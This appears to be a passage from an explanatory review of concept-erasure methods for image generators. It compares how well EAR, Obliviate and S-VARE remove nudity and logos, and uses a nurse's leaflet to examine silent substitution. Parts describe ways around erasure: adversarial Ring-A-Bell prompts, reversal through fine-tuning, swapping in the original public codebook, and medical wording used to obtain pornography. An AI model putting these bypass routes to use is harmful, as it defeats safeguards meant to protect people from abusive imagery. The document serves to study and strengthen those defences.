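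Shakibania and colleagues compared two of the methods directly on Janus-Pro. Nudity fell from 62 percent of pictures to 28 percent with EAR and 18 percent with Obliviate. FID (an image-quality measure where lower is better) was 31.6 for EAR and 12.3 for Obliviate. EAR also barely reduced the Coca-Cola logo, from 88 to 86 percent. The comparison comes from Obliviate's developers, who tuned its strength for each subject on this model, but the difference in image quality is large and agrees with what EAR's developers found.

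### Other wordings, more subjects and further training

Erasing a subject is of little use if a synonym brings it back. S-VARE's training prompts for nudity contain only the word "naked", but in the published samples it also works with synonyms. On Ring-A-Bell, a collection of prompts designed to get around erasure, S-VARE reduced the share of pictures containing nudity from 76 to 7 percent on Infinity-2B, and Obliviate reduced it from 92 to 3 percent on Liquid.

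However, those prompts were written to defeat diffusion models, and nobody adapted them to the models in these tests. The results would probably be worse against a determined attacker. Shakibania's team says its method still needs testing against prompts optimised for the erased model and against hidden triggers planted before the erasure.

How well Obliviate works also depends on how the developer describes the subject. A long description worked better than a single word for nudity, but the name worked better for Coca-Cola. Training on a description of the white lettering on a red background left the logo in 55 percent of Liquid's pictures and 91 percent of Emu3-Gen's.

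A real policy forbids many things, and erasures can interfere with each other. Obliviate trained a separate change for each of several objects and merged them. With one or two objects, none remained detectable, but the average detection rate rose to 12 percent with three and 48 percent with five. S-VARE did better by training on ten objects together, which left a detection rate of 3.7 percent, although FID rose to 34.2.

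None of the six papers reports whether further fine-tuning brings an erased subject back, but it plausibly could. Obliviate needed only 30 steps to remove most nudity from Emu3-Gen, so reversing the change may also take little training. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as teaching the model a new art style, might weaken the erasure.

The papers also don't test whether a model will extend or alter a user's picture that already contains the erased subject. Obliviate may have an advantage here, because it trains on pictures that contain the subject and teaches the model to move away from it partway through. S-VARE trains only on the harmless picture's grids, so its model gets no training in moving away from a subject that is already there.

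### A leaflet on breast self-examination

Suppose a nurse asks for a drawing of a woman examining her bare breasts in a mirror, for a leaflet on the early signs of breast cancer. The policy allows medical nudity, but the developer has erased nudity from the model.

One of S-VARE's training pairs is very close to this request: it replaces a naked person standing in front of a mirror with the same person in clothes. The nurse would therefore probably get a well-drawn woman in a T-shirt looking at her reflection, with none of the dimpled skin the leaflet needs to show. The model wouldn't mention the change, because all six methods train it only to draw something else, not to explain. This is silent substitution again, and rephrasing the request won't help if the erasure works.

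Erasure seems to leave the model's ability to read pictures mostly intact. Janus-Pro's score on an object-recognition test fell only from 87.8 to about 87.5 after Obliviate removed up to five objects. A developer could therefore train the erased model to compare its drawing with the request and tell the nurse what is missing, but she still wouldn't get the drawing she asked for.

Erasure can't make an exception for the nurse, because the changed weights apply to every request and the user's purpose plays no part in the training. Obliviate's longer description of nudity lists the naked body alongside pornography. NudeNet, the detector most of these teams use, detects exposed body parts whether they appear in a leaflet or in pornography. A method could therefore score worse for preserving the nurse's drawing.

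A developer could add medical prompts to the part of S-VARE's loss that protects other subjects. The model might then draw a medical leaflet correctly, but it would also draw a pornographic picture for anyone who described it in medical terms. Changing the weights can't distinguish between two people who type the same sentence for different reasons. A checker outside the model might be able to, because it can consider the rest of the conversation, the finished picture and whether the account belongs to a hospital.

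Despite this objection, the case for erasure is strongest for models that anyone can download. Their users can leave out any outside checker, as well as run-time methods such as Wang and colleagues' ScaleErasure, which adjusts a coarse-to-fine model's predictions without changing its weights. Altered weights come with the file. For an open model, the realistic alternative to erasure may be no protection at all, and a developer could reasonably decide that preventing thousands of abusive pictures is worth the loss of the nurse's drawing. Erasure works only if it comes before the first release, since people will keep copies of the original model. Users can replace an edited codebook especially easily if the old one is already public.

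The nurse's objection doesn't apply to sexual images of children, because no legitimate picture would be lost. But Obliviate and VCE start by generating the forbidden subject with the original model, which a developer must not do in this case. S-VARE's training step needs only the harmless picture, though testing the result would raise the same problem. A developer might therefore remove all nudity from the open version and keep the original model on its own servers, behind checks, for hospitals and others who need medical drawings.
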